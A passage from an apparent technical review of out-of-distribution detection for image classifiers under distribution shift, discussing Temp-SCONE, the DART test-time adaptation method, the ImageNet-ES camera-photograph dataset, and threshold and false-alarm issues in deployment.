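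The term seems to help when change is gradual, though the benefit is clearer for accuracy than for detection. But the network received new labelled images in every period, and the covariate-shifted images were still made by adding noise or blur to ordinary ones in software. Neither series therefore tests whether a classifier trained on old images works on later ones. The Yearbook outliers are also photographs of faces, but from another collection, so detecting them may depend more on differences in style than on new content.

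When the change was abrupt, the regularisation term did not consistently improve results. Naiknaware and colleagues moved a network from CIFAR-10 to three other datasets in turn. With house numbers as outliers and Gaussian noise as the shift, the convolutional network's final FPR95 was 80.3% for SCONE and 89.2% for both versions of Temp-SCONE. With blur instead of noise, it was 85.9% for SCONE and 75.1% for the average-confidence version. The transformer's results hardly changed.

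The abrupt tests are hard to interpret. At the second step, the convolutional network labelled about 5% of the clean images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Mismatched labels could explain this, because the second collection, Imagenette, has mostly different classes from CIFAR-10. A confidence term could hardly have fixed the problem, whatever its cause.

### Adapting the detector during use

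A penalty has to prepare the network for a shift before it happens. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and adapt the detector as the data changes. DART, Lee and colleagues' method, does this with the two reference points described earlier, one for known inputs and one for outliers.

In the first batch, DART splits the images into two groups by softmax confidence, using the threshold that makes the groups differ most. Each group's average features become its first reference point. In each later batch, DART scores the images by their relative distance to the two points, splits them again, discards those unusually far from their point and moves each point 20% of the way to its group's new average. If snow moves the features of known images from 0 to 1, their reference point reaches $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ after five batches.

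DART does this in several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise does the most damage in the deep layers, while blur does the most in the shallow ones. It also checks every ten batches whether the two points have swapped places.

DART's average AUROC was 89.1% on ImageNet with the 15 corruptions applied at full strength to both known images and outliers. The next best method reached 80.0%, which gives the reported gain of 9 points. FPR95 fell from 59.3% to 19.2%. However, the gain depended on the outliers, and was only 0.8 points on ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs of other classes. On CIFAR-100, DART's AUROC was 77.7%, below the 83.6% of OODD, which also adapts during use but keeps stored training features.

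DART needs no labels, training data or retraining, and it can run on a network already trained with a penalty, such as the CIFAR-100 network in these tests, which used AugMix. But it has requirements for the stream that a trained penalty doesn't have.

The first is a supply of outliers. Half of the images in each main test batch were outliers. When Lee and colleagues varied this proportion with ImageNet as the known set, AUROC was 96.5% with half outliers, 93.9% with 20% and 70.3% with 10%. Starting with five balanced batches and moving the points more slowly raised AUROC to 96.2% with 10% outliers, and it was still 89.2% with 1%. But someone must already have found enough outliers to make the balanced batches.

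Known inputs and outliers must also undergo roughly the same shift. When the known images had the strongest corruption and the outliers a milder one, AUROC fell below 0.4%, so DART ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Lee and colleagues consider such a mismatch unlikely within one scene. That is reasonable for weather, but less obviously so when one of several cameras feeding the same stream has a dirty lens.

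Another difficulty is that the splitting rule always produces two groups, even if a batch contains no outliers. A car that meets nothing unusual for an hour would therefore need another rule for deciding when to raise an alarm.

### Real cameras and real light

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created the shifts by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each picture many times, with the room lights on or off and with different camera sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

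In their most useful experiment for judging simulated shifts, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different mixtures of training images and measured its accuracy on images corrupted by software and on the camera photographs.

| Training images | Software corruptions | Camera photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4 | 49.1 |
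| Half replaced by camera photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half replaced, with all the software alterations | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment improved accuracy on software corruptions by about 6 points but did not improve it on the camera photographs. The same two methods gave some of the best full-spectrum results in OpenOOD, though this experiment measured accuracy, not detection. Elsewhere in the paper, a ready-made network trained with both methods reached 61.4% on the camera photographs, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one, but it had also learned from a larger collection. Still, the table shows that a gain on simulated shifts does not necessarily carry over to real ones.

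The camera also changed the ranking of detectors. Baek and colleagues counted a photograph as an outlier if the classifier mislabelled it, much as outlier-aware accuracy does. By this standard the softmax score beat ViM, although ViM was better at flagging unknown classes in ordinary pictures. ViM accepted many photographs taken at camera settings where the classifier was almost always wrong, whereas it had flagged far too many sketches. A penalty that makes features less sensitive could help with the sketches, but it would be wrong for photographs too dark to classify, which should be flagged.

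Changing the camera settings is sometimes the better remedy. The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 32.2% of the photographs correctly with automatic exposure, 50.2% on average over the manual settings and 80.1% with the best manual setting. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting using the test labels, so 80.1% is an upper limit for those settings. Even so, the gain is far larger than any from the training images.

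The photos in ImageNet-ES are of images on a glowing screen, which does not reflect light as a solid object does, and nothing in the scene moves. The unknown-class images were not rephotographed, so researchers can't use the dataset to test whether a detector separates known from unknown objects under the same camera and light.

### From test set to working system

Camelyon17 comes closer to that situation, since healthy tissue and tumours pass through the same scanner. But the hospital is already looking for tumours. Anomalies that a deployed system's makers did not anticipate, such as a rare infection or a folded slide, are harder to handle, and a benchmark built around one named anomaly cannot measure how well the system detects them.

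These tests also do not check how a threshold chosen under the old conditions performs under the new ones. DART's figures, for example, come from scoring each batch separately and averaging the results. A hospital would choose its threshold on slides it already has, then install the new scanner and see how many healthy slides the detector flags at that threshold. The main results of PCIR and the teacher-student method do not report this number.

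The share of outliers also affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, and that a detector catches all of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Finding out whether people would keep checking those flags, and what they would do with them, requires records from systems in use, which none of these data sets contain.
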